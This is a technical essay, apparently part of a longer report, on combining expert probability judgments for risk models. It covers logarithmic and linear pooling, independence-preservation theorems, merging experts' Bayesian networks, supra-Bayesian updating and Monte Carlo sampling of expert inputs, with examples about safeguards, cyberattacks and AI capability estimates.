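The logarithmic pool kept the two safeguards independent when the analyst listed all four combinations of failures, but it can't always preserve independence on longer lists. Genest and Wagner proved in 1987 that with five or more cases, the only rules in a large class that preserve every shared independence are those that follow a single expert. Dietrich and List note that this class includes every linear, logarithmic and multiplicative pool that doesn't just follow one expert. With four or fewer cases, some other rules also preserve every shared independence.

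The logarithmic pool shows why the number matters. If all the probabilities are positive, two uncertain events can be independent only if all four of their combinations are possible. With four cases, each combination is a single case, and independence means that

P(both) × P(neither) = P(only A) × P(only B)

Geometric means preserve equations between products, so if such an equation holds for every expert, it also holds for the pool. With five cases, one of the combinations contains two cases, so the analyst has to add their probabilities, and geometric means don't preserve sums.

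Suppose the analyst splits the outcome "both safeguards fail" in two, according to whether a fire or a flood follows. Expert 1 thinks 90 percent of such failures would lead to a fire, and expert 2 thinks 10 percent would. Both still consider the safeguards independent. The logarithmic pool now gives safeguard A a 44.4 percent probability of failing, and B the same. It gives a 16.7 percent probability that both fail, compared with 19.8 percent if the failures were independent. The pool therefore implies that B is less likely to fail if A has failed, although neither expert believes that.

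According to Koliander and colleagues, if every expert's distribution is a product of one factor for each node, the logarithmic pool of those distributions is too. An analyst who pools the nodes' joint distribution, without splitting its cases further, therefore keeps the nodes independent if every expert treats them as independent. Preserving independence between nodes is a weaker requirement than preserving it between every pair of events. Other weaker requirements protect only the independences shown in a network's diagram.

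Some rules outside Genest and Wagner's class preserve every shared independence without always following the same expert. For example, an analyst could adopt the entire distribution of whichever expert gives the highest odds of "both fail" against "neither fails". The result is one expert's distribution, so it keeps any independence the experts share. The rule is also externally Bayesian, because shared evidence multiplies these odds by the same amount for every expert. However, it lacks marginalization consistency, and a tiny change in one expert's answer can switch the output from one expert's view to another's. Lehrer and Wagner thought it would be very difficult to describe all the rules that preserve independence without the requirement that makes pools linear.

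### The rules compared

Genest and Zidek surveyed much of this field in February 1986. They classified the proposed solutions, focusing mainly on how groups form a consensus and how a decision maker should use experts. They covered only some aspects of group decision making and suggested directions for further research. Genest and Wagner published their theorem the following year.

Koliander and colleagues later compared ten pooling rules on twelve properties. The table covers the properties that matter most for a risk model. A rule has the "private evidence" property if evidence known to one expert has the same effect as it would if the whole group received it after pooling.

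| Rule | Marginalization consistency | Keeps unanimous opinions | Every shared independence | Independence between nodes | External Bayesianity | Private evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Logarithmic pool | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other power means | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Multiplicative pool | No | No | No | If the fixed factor allows it | No | Yes |
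| Fixed distribution | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The power means are a family of averages that includes the linear and logarithmic pools. A rule between those two has neither the linear pool's marginalization consistency nor the logarithmic pool's external Bayesianity. Counting properties is a poor way to choose a rule, because dictatorship has ten of the twelve, and Koliander and colleagues cite it as a rule that satisfies many axioms without being useful.

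### Experts who exaggerate

Recent theorems add the requirement that experts shouldn't gain by misreporting their opinions. Suppose one expert believes an event has a 90 percent probability and another believes it has a 50 percent probability. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is 75 percent. If the first expert reports 98.8 percent instead, the pool rises to 90 percent, which is that expert's real opinion.

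*Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (Feys, 2026) is mainly about cryptocurrency exchanges that set prices by formula, but it includes a theorem about opinion pools which proves that this problem is general. With at least three outcomes, no externally Bayesian pool can prevent this kind of manipulation if it also treats the experts alike, responds continuously to their answers and isn't degenerate. Here, an expert gains if a false report brings the pool closer to their true opinion, with closeness measured by the ratios between probabilities. With two outcomes, a pool can prevent the manipulation. The median, for example, gives an expert no reason to exaggerate, since moving an answer further from the middle on the same side doesn't change the result.

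*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) extends the older theorems beyond yes-or-no judgments to a wide class of others, such as estimates of quantities. One of its requirements, which averaging fails, is that the group's answer shouldn't change if a member adopts it. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, but it rises if one member switches from 10 to 15. Another requirement is that the group's judgment on one variable should ignore members' judgments on other variables. The paper questions this when the other variables seem relevant, but keeps the requirement because it helps to prevent manipulation.

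### Are the requirements reasonable?

Dietrich and List argue that the conditions a pool should meet depend on its purpose. If the pool is meant to represent the members fairly, it makes sense for the group's probability of an event to depend on the members' probabilities for that event. If it is meant to give the best estimate from all their information, even keeping a probability they all share can be a mistake, because experts who reach the same probability from different private evidence may together have grounds for a more extreme one.

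Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, defend the linear pool despite its failure to preserve independence, mainly because it preserves a consensus about the evidence and other rules don't. Evidence supports a hypothesis if it is more likely under that hypothesis than overall. If the experts agree on the likelihoods, and the agreed likelihood is higher than each expert's overall probability for the evidence, it is also higher than the average of those probabilities, so the pool also treats the evidence as support. In Jehle and Fitelson's example, where averaging reversed a connection that both people saw, the two disagreed about the likelihoods.

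Stewart and Ojea Quintana offer another way out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*. They argue that a group doesn't always need a single distribution, and extend the theory to groups whose opinion is a set of distributions. If the set contains only the experts' own distributions, each one keeps the independences the experts share. Updating or merging cases also gives the same result before or after pooling, because the analyst does it separately for each expert. For the two safeguards, however, the set gives probabilities of 1 and 81 percent, so a regulator can't tell from it whether the risk is below 30 percent.

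### Pooling as one person's inference

The statistician Dennis Lindley rejected choosing a formula by its properties. In *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution* (1986), he criticized one such set of axioms because it led to a conflict between discrete and continuous cases that a coherent approach would avoid. In a later comment he wrote that "invention of a rule smacks of adhockery". He favored the supra-Bayesian approach, which treats what experts say like any other data and updates on it with Bayes' rule.

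A supra-Bayesian decision maker starts with a prior probability and estimates how likely the experts would be to give their answers if the event were going to happen, and if it weren't. Suppose the prior probability of an accident is 10 percent and an expert says 50 percent. The decision maker thinks this expert would give that answer in 30 percent of cases where an accident was going to happen and 10 percent of cases where it wasn't. The answer therefore triples the odds, from 1/9 to 1/3, and the probability rises to 25 percent.

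Now a second expert with the same record also says 50 percent. If the experts' answers are independent given what will happen, the odds triple again and the probability becomes 50 percent. If the second expert always copies the first, the probability stays at 25 percent. So the same two answers can lead to different probabilities, and the result need not match the experts' answer even when they agree. A fixed pooling formula can't distinguish these cases unless the analyst builds the difference into the weights.

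A supra-Bayesian's probabilities are consistent across events because they all come from one joint distribution. New evidence also leads to the same result whenever it arrives, as long as the supra-Bayesian knows which experts had already seen it. But the supra-Bayesian's probability of an event need not depend only on what the experts said about that event, and two events need not stay independent once the experts' answers reveal something about who is reliable.

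For the two safeguards, a supra-Bayesian can also arrive at a figure between those of the two pooling orders. Suppose the decision maker thinks that one of the two experts is right about each safeguard, with equal probability. Let s be the probability that the expert who is right about A is also right about B. The probability that both safeguards fail is then

0.41s + 0.09(1 − s)

This matches output pooling if s is 1 and node pooling if s is 0.5. A decision maker who thinks s is 0.75 should use neither, and would put the probability of harm at 33 percent.

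Someone has to supply s and many other numbers like it. If nine experts each answer a question about each of ten yes-or-no nodes, the decision maker has 90 answers to interpret. A complete analysis needs a joint distribution of those answers for each of the 1,024 combinations of outcomes. Nobody can specify these distributions directly, so the decision maker needs a simplified model of the experts.

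*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) develops a model that allows for dependence between experts and is fairly easy to solve when the distributions are normal. Dependence can matter a great deal. If nine experts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as that of 1.8 independent experts.

Some simplified models yield the familiar linear and geometric pools. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, show that a linear pool that includes the decision maker's own prior correctly applies Bayes' rule if the decision maker has specified only the average answer expected from each expert and wants a formula that meets a certain consistency condition. *Support for geometric pooling* finds that geometric pooling can also match the supra-Bayesian answer under certain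 assumptions.

But the usual linear pool fails under a stricter model of expertise. *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) defines an expert as someone who shares the decision maker's view of the world but knows more. After hearing from only one such expert, the decision maker would adopt that expert's probability. The paper finds that a linear pool of two such experts and the prior can't give positive weight to all three. With a prior of 10 percent, for example, hearing one expert say 50 percent would raise the decision maker's probability to 50 percent. If two experts with independent evidence both said 50 percent, it would rise to 90 percent, which no average of 10, 50 and 50 can reach.

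Lindley's comment on this paper offers a simpler solution for such experts, in which the decision maker tells the second expert what the first said and then adopts only the second expert's answer.

McConway, another commentator, doubted that experts of this kind exist in practice, since the definition doesn't allow people to disagree honestly about the same information. Genest and Schervish also thought such experts would be rare, because decision makers usually know something that the expert doesn't. However, McConway added that every method proposed so far makes restrictive and probably unrealistic assumptions.

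He also recalled Simon French's distinction between a panel that advises one decision maker and a group that is jointly responsible for the decision. Supra-Bayesian methods are designed for the advisory panel. When a developer, an auditor and a regulator all use the same risk estimate, they may have different priors and trust different experts, so each could correctly reach a different answer from the same expert judgments.

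## Can experts' networks be merged while keeping the model's structure?

Genest and Wagner's theorem covers every pair of events that the experts consider independent, including many that no modeler cares about. For example, experts might agree that "node 3 happens without node 7" is independent of "node 7 happens, or node 4 happens without node 2". A Bayesian network can't express this kind of independence. Modelers mainly want to keep the diagram, where a missing arrow usually reflects a deliberate judgment that two things are unconnected.

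In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman studied whether pooling can preserve the diagram when every expert has drawn the same one. They first required only that two nodes stay independent if every expert considers them independent. With three or more nodes, no rule can always meet this requirement if it preserves unanimous opinions, doesn't always adopt the same expert's opinion, and makes the ratio of two cases' pooled probabilities depend only on the experts' probabilities for those cases. The linear and logarithmic pools both meet these three conditions, so neither can always keep the nodes independent.

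The problem comes from the third node. Suppose it splits the outcome "neither safeguard fails" into two cases with probabilities x and y. Whether the safeguards are independent depends only on x + y, so the two cases' combined weight in the pool should depend only on each expert's value of x + y. A rule that weighs each case using only the experts' probabilities for that case can meet this condition only by adding probabilities, as the linear pool does, but the linear pool makes even two independent nodes dependent.

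### Which diagrams survive

Pennock and Wellman traced the impossibility to nodes that are independent at first but become dependent when someone learns the state of a third node. Suppose an alarm sounds only when safeguard A or safeguard B fails. The failures are independent, but someone who hears the alarm and finds that A has held can conclude that B has failed. In the diagram, A and B each have an arrow to the alarm, with no arrow between them.

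The logarithmic pool keeps a different kind of independence. If every expert thinks that the rest of the network gives no further information about a node once its parents, its children and its children's other parents are known, this is also true in the pool.

| Diagram that the experts share | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Two unconnected nodes | Usually lost | Kept |
| A chain, such as break-in → spread → encryption | Usually lost | Kept |
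| One cause with two effects | Usually lost | Kept |
| Two unconnected causes with one effect | Usually lost | Usually lost |

The earlier example, in which a fire or a flood followed the failure of both safeguards, has the shape shown in the last row. Because the experts disagreed about what would follow if both safeguards failed, pooling lowered the weight of that combination alone and made the safeguards dependent. If the experts had agreed about the effect, the safeguards would have stayed independent. This helps with fault trees, because the rule that a harm occurs only if both safeguards fail is part of the model's logic and no expert disputes it.

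An analyst can represent the new dependence by adding an arrow between every pair of nodes that share a child. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (2012) defines a graph as decomposable if an arrow connects every pair of parents that share a child. The logarithmic pool keeps any decomposable graph that the experts share. But the extra arrows can require a lot of computation when many causes share one effect.

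### Pooling one table at a time

Node pooling keeps any diagram the experts share, because the analyst pools only the numbers in each probability table and leaves the arrows alone. However, the result can depend on which way the arrows point. Pennock and Wellman give an example with two events, X and Y, and an arrow from X to Y.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happens | 20% | 80% | 50% |
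| Y happens if X does | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Y happens if X doesn't | 60% | 30% | 45% |

The averages imply that Y has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 52.5 percent. If the experts keep the same beliefs but draw the arrow from Y to X, they state Y's probability directly, as 56 and 70 percent, and the average is 63 percent. Logarithmic pooling in each table has the same problem, giving 53 percent when the arrow runs from X to Y and 63 percent when it runs from Y to X.

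No other table-by-table rule avoids this problem unless it is a dictatorship or overrides unanimous opinions. A table-by-table rule pools the first node's probabilities without regard to the other nodes, and pools the last node's probabilities given all the others. If the order didn't matter, any node could come first or last, so the rule would need both marginalization consistency and external Bayesianity, which Genest had already shown to conflict.

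In a model of an attack, the order of events usually determines which way the arrows point, because attackers have to break in before they can spread. The direction is less obvious between an AI system's ability and its test results. Experts could estimate either how likely a capable system is to pass the test or how likely a system that passes is to be capable, and the analyst would get a different pooled network depending on which they estimated.

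### Why disagreement about consequences makes a cause less likely

Pooling whole networks with the logarithmic pool avoids the dependence on arrows, but it changes the probabilities of the parent nodes. Let Pᵢ(a) be expert i's probability that a parent node is in state a, and Pᵢ(b|a) the probability that its child is then in state b. The expert's joint probability is the product of the two, so the logarithmic pool of the joint distributions is

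P(a, b) = c × [P₁(a)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(a)^wₙ] × [P₁(b|a)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(b|a)^wₙ]

Here c is the rescaling constant. To get the parent's probability, the analyst adds up the child's states:

P(a) = c × [P₁(a)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(a)^wₙ] × Z(a)

Z(a) = Σ_b P₁(b|a)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(b|a)^wₙ

Dividing P(a, b) by P(a) gives the same child's table the analyst would get by pooling it separately. The parent's table differs from the one node pooling gives by the factor Z(a).

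Z(a) extends the earlier overlap for split cases to any number of experts and any weights. It is 1 if the experts agree about what follows from a and less than 1 otherwise. If they disagree more about the consequences of one parent state than about those of another, the first state loses probability in the pool.

In the running example's three-leaf tree, the experts disagree about whether B will fail after A has failed. If A holds, the tree ends, so there are no further events for them to disagree about.

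| State of A | Geometric mean | Z | Product | Whole tree pooled | Node pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0.30 | √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.60 | 0.18 | 37.5% | 50% |
| Holds | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 62.5% | 50% |

The probability that A fails drops from 50 to 37.5 percent because the experts disagree about B. If A has failed, B has a 50 percent probability of failing under both methods. The probability that both safeguards fail is therefore 37.5 percent times 50 percent, or 18.8 percent, which matches the tree's earlier answer. If the tree also included B's state when A holds, the experts would disagree just as much in that branch. Z would then be 0.6 for both states of A and would cancel, so A's probability of failing would stay at 50 percent.

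The same factor explains why the pooled probability that an AI model had an ability was 6.3 percent, even though both experts had put it at 10 percent. They agreed about how an incapable model would do on the test but disagreed about how a capable one would.

In a long chain, pooling the whole tree lowers the probabilities of the early steps the most, because more of the disagreement comes after them. In the earlier four-step attack, the experts gave every step success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Pooling the steps separately gives each one 75 percent, or 31.6 percent for the whole attack. Pooling the whole tree gives the successive steps 70, 71, 73 and 75 percent, which multiply to the 27.2 percent found before.

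The logarithmic pool can make a break-in less likely because experts disagree about what the intruders would do next. It's hard to see why it should, even though a supporter could argue that the pool weighs complete scenarios, and that a scenario should lose weight when one expert finds it implausible. The effect will often lower the estimated risk too, because experts usually agree that nothing much happens if an attack fails at the start, and disagree about what happens if it succeeds.

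An analyst who still wants this pool can use Pennock and Wellman's algorithm, which avoids listing every combination of outcomes. It pools the last node's table on its own, then works backward, correcting each earlier table for the ones after it. For the linear pool, they suggest keeping the experts' networks separate and averaging the networks' probabilities for each question, which is output pooling.

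### A justification for pooling table by table

Faria and Smith reject the requirement that a pool depend only on the experts' joint distributions. They consider the argument for it weak, because a group should be able to use the fact that some members know more about particular variables. In their setting, the group has agreed on a decomposable graph but disagrees about its probabilities.

They require external Bayesianity for each table separately, and only for evidence that leaves the agreed graph intact. They call the likelihood of such evidence "cutting". A cutting likelihood splits into one factor for each node, and each factor depends only on that node, its parents and earlier observations. An inspection of safeguard A satisfies this condition. A report that exactly one of two independent safeguards has failed does not, because it would make the safeguards dependent even for a single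 expert. Anyone who believes the report and then learns that A has failed will conclude that B has held.

Each table needs a logarithmic pool with weights that add up to one if the pool must also keep unanimous opinions and the pooled ratio between two states of a node must depend only on the experts' probabilities for those states. The analyst rescales each row of a table separately, so disagreement about a child doesn't affect its parent, and the probability that A fails stays at 50 percent.

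The weights can differ between rows of the same table as well as between nodes. For example, an attacker may get in through a software flaw or a stolen password. A malware specialist could have three-quarters of the weight on what happens after a flaw, and a fraud specialist three-quarters on what happens after a stolen password. *Graphical Bayesian models in multivariate expert judgements and conditional external Bayesianity* (Faria, 1996) adds that these pools avoid the impossibility theorems about preserving independence, and works out when linear pools can also meet the table-by-table requirement.

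The direction of the arrows still matters. A network with an arrow between every pair of its n nodes has n! possible orderings (24 for four nodes), each with its own class of pools. Faria and Smith expect the group to choose an ordering based on when things happen or become known. They also argue against drawing every possible arrow to be safe, because the group would then have to decide which of two unrelated sets of variables comes first.

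Leonelli and Smith take the division of expertise further in *Using Graphical Models and Multi-attribute Utility Theory for Probabilistic Uncertainty Handling*. They describe a support system for nuclear emergencies in which six panels share one agreed graph and each supplies the tables for its own subject. Engineers cover the power plant and how much radioactive material is released, environmental experts cover how it spreads through air and water, and doctors cover its effects on health. The panels have to pass on their uncertainty as well as their best guesses, because treating uncertain inputs as known can lead to the wrong choice of countermeasure. Since each table belongs to one panel, nobody has to pool judgments across panels, but the method assumes the experts within a panel can agree.

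### Premises and conclusions

The idea of pooling basic events first supports node pooling without relying on graphs. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, call these events premises and require the group's probability for each premise to depend only on its members' probabilities for that premise. For example, the group could calculate a probability for "rain and heat" from its pooled probabilities for rain and for heat and a pooled estimate of their correlation. In the two-safeguard example, both experts put the correlation at zero, so a linear pool of the premises gives the same 25 percent as node pooling.

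People usually judge a combination of events by thinking about its parts, so it makes sense for a group to do the same. Dietrich and List add that agreement on a combination can be spurious if people disagree about the parts. In the earlier case, both experts put the chance of a double failure at 9 percent, but one distrusted only safeguard A and the other only safeguard B, so it is less clear that the group should have to keep that figure. The proposal's weakness is that no formal test identifies the basic events, and another modeler could divide the same problem differently.

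The choice of premises also limits the choice of pool. In one of their examples, the premises are that carbon dioxide is above some threshold, that such a level would make Arctic summers ice-free, and that Arctic summers are ice-free. The first two together imply the third. If the group must also preserve the experts' shared certainty whenever they all agree that one premise implies another, it has to use a linear pool with the same weights for every premise. The group then can't give an oceanographer extra weight on sea ice alone. If the premises are just two logically unrelated events, such as two safeguard failures, nonlinear pools are also possible.

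With yes-or-no judgments, similar requirements lead to dictatorship. Kornhauser and Sager had already described the choice between premises and conclusions in a legal setting in 1986. *Paradoxes* explains their example, in which a defendant is liable if a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. Two of three judges accept each of these points, but only one accepts both. The defendant is therefore liable if the judges vote on each point but not if they vote on the verdict, a conflict known as the doctrinal paradox or discursive dilemma.

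List, in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, gives an example with a committee of climate experts:

| | Emissions exceed a threshold | Exceeding it would cause significant warming | There will be significant warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The premise-based procedure corresponds to node pooling, and the conclusion-based procedure to output pooling. A majority vote is the median if "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, so the conflict between the procedures is an extreme case of the earlier result that the median of the products can differ from the product of the medians. Averaging reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, since node pooling gives 2/3 × 2/3 = 44 percent and output pooling gives 33 percent. Node pooling is higher here because each expert who rejects one premise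 accepts the other, which makes the covariance negative.

List connects the two procedures to a debate about whether groups should agree on their reasons or only on what to do. In another of his examples, legislators unanimously want to protect a natural habitat, but a majority rejects each proposed reason for doing so. Voting only on the conclusion lets them act anyway, while voting on the premises gives a group reasons that support its decision. Risk modelers face a similar choice. A developer who reports 41 percent from output pooling can't justify it to a regulator by listing the average failure probabilities, because those averages are 0.5 each and multiply to 25 percent.

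### When the experts draw different graphs

If the experts disagree about the causal graph, the group can settle it first, as Bradley and colleagues propose, and then pool the probabilities for each table. One condition for settling the graph is that whether the group draws an arrow should depend only on whether each expert drew it, with no bias for or against including it. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) later applied this two-stage method to several causal models at once.

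Majority voting with an odd number of experts meets this condition, but it can produce a loop, which a Bayesian network can't contain. Suppose one expert thinks A causes B and B causes C, another thinks B causes C and C causes A, and a third thinks C causes A and A causes B. Each of the three arrows has two votes out of three, so all three are kept and form a loop. The group can prevent this by first agreeing on the order of the nodes in time and allowing only arrows from earlier nodes to later ones.

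In the second stage, some experts' answers may no longer match the graph. If the group keeps an arrow that an expert left out, the analyst can use that expert's single probability in every row. If the group drops an arrow that an expert drew, the analyst has to average over the missing parent. Suppose an expert gives A a 50 percent probability of failure, and gives B a 90 percent probability if A has failed and 30 percent otherwise. Dropping the arrow turns these answers into a single 60 percent probability for B, which hides a connection that the expert considered strong.

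For the logarithmic pool, Pennock and Wellman keep every link that any expert drew. In each expert's graph, the analyst links parents that share a child and drops the direction of the arrows, then merges the results into one undirected graph. The analyst then adds links where necessary and gives them all directions, which produces a Bayesian network that can represent the pool. Keeping every link is cautious because two nodes can still be independent when an arrow joins them, so an unneeded arrow is safer than a missing one. But each extra yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows in a node's probability table, so the merged network may be too large to use.

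Experts may also cover different parts of the problem. Massa and Lauritzen's *Combining Statistical Models* shows how to join two models that share some variables. If both models give the shared variables the same distribution, the analyst multiplies the two joint distributions and divides by the distribution of the shared variables. This keeps both original models intact and links their other variables only through the shared ones.

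When the models disagree on the shared variables, there is no single obvious way to join them. Suppose one expert models how intruders break in and spread, and gives spreading a 30 percent probability. Another models spreading and damage, and thinks intruders spread 60 percent of the time and do serious damage in half of those cases. The probability of serious damage is then 15 percent using the first expert's figure for spreading and 30 percent using the second's. Massa and Lauritzen define one combination that allows only consistent pairs of distributions, which would produce no combined model here, and another that would keep both the 15 and 30 percent answers.

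An analyst can also leave the graphs unmerged. Pennock and Wellman describe a system that Ng and Abramson built in 1994 to diagnose lymphatic diseases. It stores each expert's network separately and combines the probabilities only when a user asks a question. The experts don't have to agree on causes or even use the same nodes, as long as they mean the same thing by the output.

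## How should experts' inputs be sampled in a Monte Carlo simulation?

In most of the examples so far, each expert gave one number per node, so the analyst could calculate every result exactly. When experts give ranges, the analyst usually uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each node, runs the model on those values, records the output and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the outputs estimates the risk, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is.

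The analyst must first turn each expert's range into a probability distribution. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, which can take many shapes but always stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as damage, they use a variant called the PERT distribution, defined by a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. If an attack will most likely do $1 million of damage but could do anything from nothing to $11 million, the mean is $2.5 million. People tend to report the most likely value, and Murray and colleagues warn that combining these values directly is statistically unsound. In this example, using the most likely value would understate the expected damage by more than half.

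### Four ways to draw the inputs

In single-expert sampling, each run uses one person's answers throughout:

1. Draw an expert at random, with probabilities equal to the experts' weights.
2. Draw a value for every node from that expert's distributions.
3. Run the model, record the output and start again.

In mixed-expert sampling, one run can combine several people's answers:

1. At each node, draw an expert afresh.
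2. Draw a value for that node from that expert's distribution.
3. Run the model, record the output and start again.

The analyst can also merge the experts before the simulation begins. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, note that analysts often want a single standard distribution to feed into a further model, not the mixture that pooling produces. With independent fitted distributions, the steps are:

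1. At each node, fit one distribution to all the experts' answers.
2. Draw a value from each node's distribution, independently of the other nodes.
3. Run the model, record the output and start again.

Finally, the analyst can keep the fitted distributions but link the draws, so that a high value at one node tends to come with a high value at another. This requires a copula, a function that describes how quantities vary together, whatever the distribution of each one. Clemen and Reilly (1999) describe how to do this with the Gaussian copula, which comes from the multivariate normal distribution:

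1. Fit one distribution per node and choose a correlation for each pair of nodes.
2. Draw a normal random number for each node, using those correlations.
3. Convert each number to its percentile. For example, 1.28 is at the 90th percentile of the standard normal distribution.
4. Take the value at that percentile of the node's own distribution.
5. Run the model, record the output and start again.

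### The two safeguards again

In the two-safeguard example, the experts gave single numbers, so each run can return only a few values.

| | Possible outputs, all equally likely | Mean | Standard deviation | Runs above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-expert sampling | 0.81, 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Mixed-expert sampling | 0.81, 0.09, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 25% |

Single-expert runs, which take every input from the same expert, give the same mean as output pooling, while mixed-expert runs, which choose an expert separately for each input, give the same mean as node pooling. The two means differ by the covariance of the experts' answers. The spread of the results also matters if a regulator asks how likely the risk is to exceed a limit. With a limit of 30 percent, half of the single-expert runs exceed it but only a quarter of the mixed-expert runs do.

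Sampling A and B independently from fitted distributions gives the same mean and standard deviation as mixed-expert sampling if each distribution has the experts' mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.4. Individual runs then return values across the whole range from 0 to 1. If the analyst draws A and B with correlation ρ, the mean becomes 0.25 + 0.16ρ, which is 33 percent for a correlation of 0.5 and reaches the single-expert figure of 41 percent only for a correlation of 1.

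Half of the mixed-expert runs combine one expert's answer for A with the other's answer for B, giving a risk of 9 percent, which neither expert believes. With nine experts and ten nodes, there are about 3.5 billion possible combinations, and only nine use the same expert's answers throughout. Some combinations can give a much higher risk than any expert's own estimate. In the earlier case where each expert distrusted a different safeguard, both put the risk at 9 percent, but a quarter of mixed-expert runs would give 81 percent.

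A combination of answers that no single expert holds could still be correct, since different experts may be right about different safeguards. But mixing answers from different experts is harder to defend when the answers depend on each other. One expert might think that few attackers get in but that those who do are skilled and will probably spread, while another thinks that many get in but few can go further. Combining the high answer from each would simulate many skilled attackers getting in, which neither expert expects.

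### When an expert's own uncertainty is linked

Single-expert sampling preserves the differences between experts, but it can miss correlations between an expert's uncertainties. For example, an expert may be unsure about both safeguards because they don't know how good AI systems will be at finding software flaws. If the AI systems turn out to be good, both safeguards are worse than the expert's average estimate. But the simulation usually draws the expert's values for A and B independently, so it pairs a high value for A with a low value for B as often as with a high one.

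The law of total covariance separates the two effects:

covariance across all runs = covariance of the experts' mean answers + average covariance in each expert's own uncertainty

Suppose one expert has a mean of 0.7 for both safeguards and the other has a mean of 0.3. Each expert's distributions have a standard deviation of 0.2, and each expert thinks the errors in their two estimates have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance of the means is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The covariance in each expert's own uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02.

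| | Covariance included | Mean probability that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-expert sampling | 0 | 25% |
| Single-expert sampling, values drawn independently | 0.04 | 29% |
| Single-expert sampling, values drawn with the expert's correlation | 0.06 | 31% |

The part that single-expert sampling misses is small here but can be larger than the part it captures. If both experts gave each input a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be no difference between the experts to preserve, and single-expert sampling would give 25 percent. If each expert's own uncertainty about the two inputs had a correlation of 0.5, the right figure would be 29.5 percent, because inputs can be dependent even when the experts agree.

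An analyst who has no correlations can check how much they might matter by repeating single-expert sampling with the same percentile of the chosen expert's distribution at every node. In the table's example, this gives 33 percent, compared with 29 percent for independent draws. If both results are on the same side of a regulator's limit, there may be little point in asking the experts for more information.

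With fitted distributions and a copula, the correlation has to cover both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. In the same example, the pooled variance at each node is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so the correct correlation is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. Each expert would have reported 0.5, because an expert's answer covers only that person's uncertainty. An analyst who used 0.5 would get 29 percent instead of 31 percent.

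Murray and colleagues chose single-expert sampling for their cyber models to account for correlated expert estimates. They considered copulas but left them out for simplicity. When a known factor such as the attacker's skill affects several steps, they recommend adding it to the network as a common parent. The simulation can then draw the skill level first, followed by each step's value given that level.

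### Asking experts about dependence

If the cause isn't known, the analyst can ask experts how strongly two quantities are related. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews the ways of asking and the evidence for each. The simplest is to ask for a correlation. Another is to ask for a conditional probability: "If safeguard B's failure rate turned out to be above your median estimate for B, how likely is it that A's would be above your median estimate for A?" An answer of 50 percent means no relationship. With a Gaussian copula, an answer of p corresponds to a correlation of sin(π(p − 0.5)), so 75 percent means a correlation of 0.71.

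A third kind of question uses pairs drawn from a population. The analyst might ask the expert how likely it is that, of two companies picked at random, the one where A fails more often is also the one where B fails more often. Ramousse, Mendoza-Lugo and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitation of Rank Correlations with Probabilities of Concordance*, used such questions in a network for estimating the condition of ventilation equipment, and respondents received them well. However, the answer describes differences between companies, which may not match how an expert's uncertainty about the average company is linked across nodes.

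Asking people directly for a correlation was the most accurate of six methods that *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared in two experiments. Werner and colleagues report that the participants were business students with some statistical training, who judged relationships such as height and weight or the returns on different stocks. Asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy, and people often gave mathematically impossible answers. Asking for joint probabilities, such as the chance that both quantities are in the lowest fifth of their ranges, was the least accurate.

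It isn't clear that this carries over to AI risk, where experts have no familiar data to draw on. In a later test, 14 experts judged links between sulphur dioxide emissions and fine particles in the air in Alabama. The three most accurate experts had given correlations directly, but the group that answered conditional probability questions did better on average. The groups worked with different versions of the model, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

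The correlations that experts give also have to be consistent with each other. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can't be below 0.62. *Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models* (2023) recommends showing experts the range that their other answers allow and asking them to reconsider any answer that falls largely outside it.

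Averaging several experts' correlations avoids this problem if each expert's set is consistent, and it tends to improve accuracy. In *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that adding experts helped more than asking one expert in several ways. But people who estimate single quantities well don't necessarily judge dependence well. In a rainfall study that Werner and colleagues describe, the best experts at one task were not the best at the other.

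The number of questions may be a bigger obstacle than their difficulty. Ten nodes have 45 pairs, and the ransomware exercise already asked each expert for 50 estimates. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* advises analysts to ask about independent quantities where they can. For example, an analyst could ask for safeguard A's failure rate and the ratio of B's rate to A's, instead of asking for both rates. If the expert sees no connection between A's rate and the ratio, the simulation can draw them independently, and B's rate will still rise and fall with A's.

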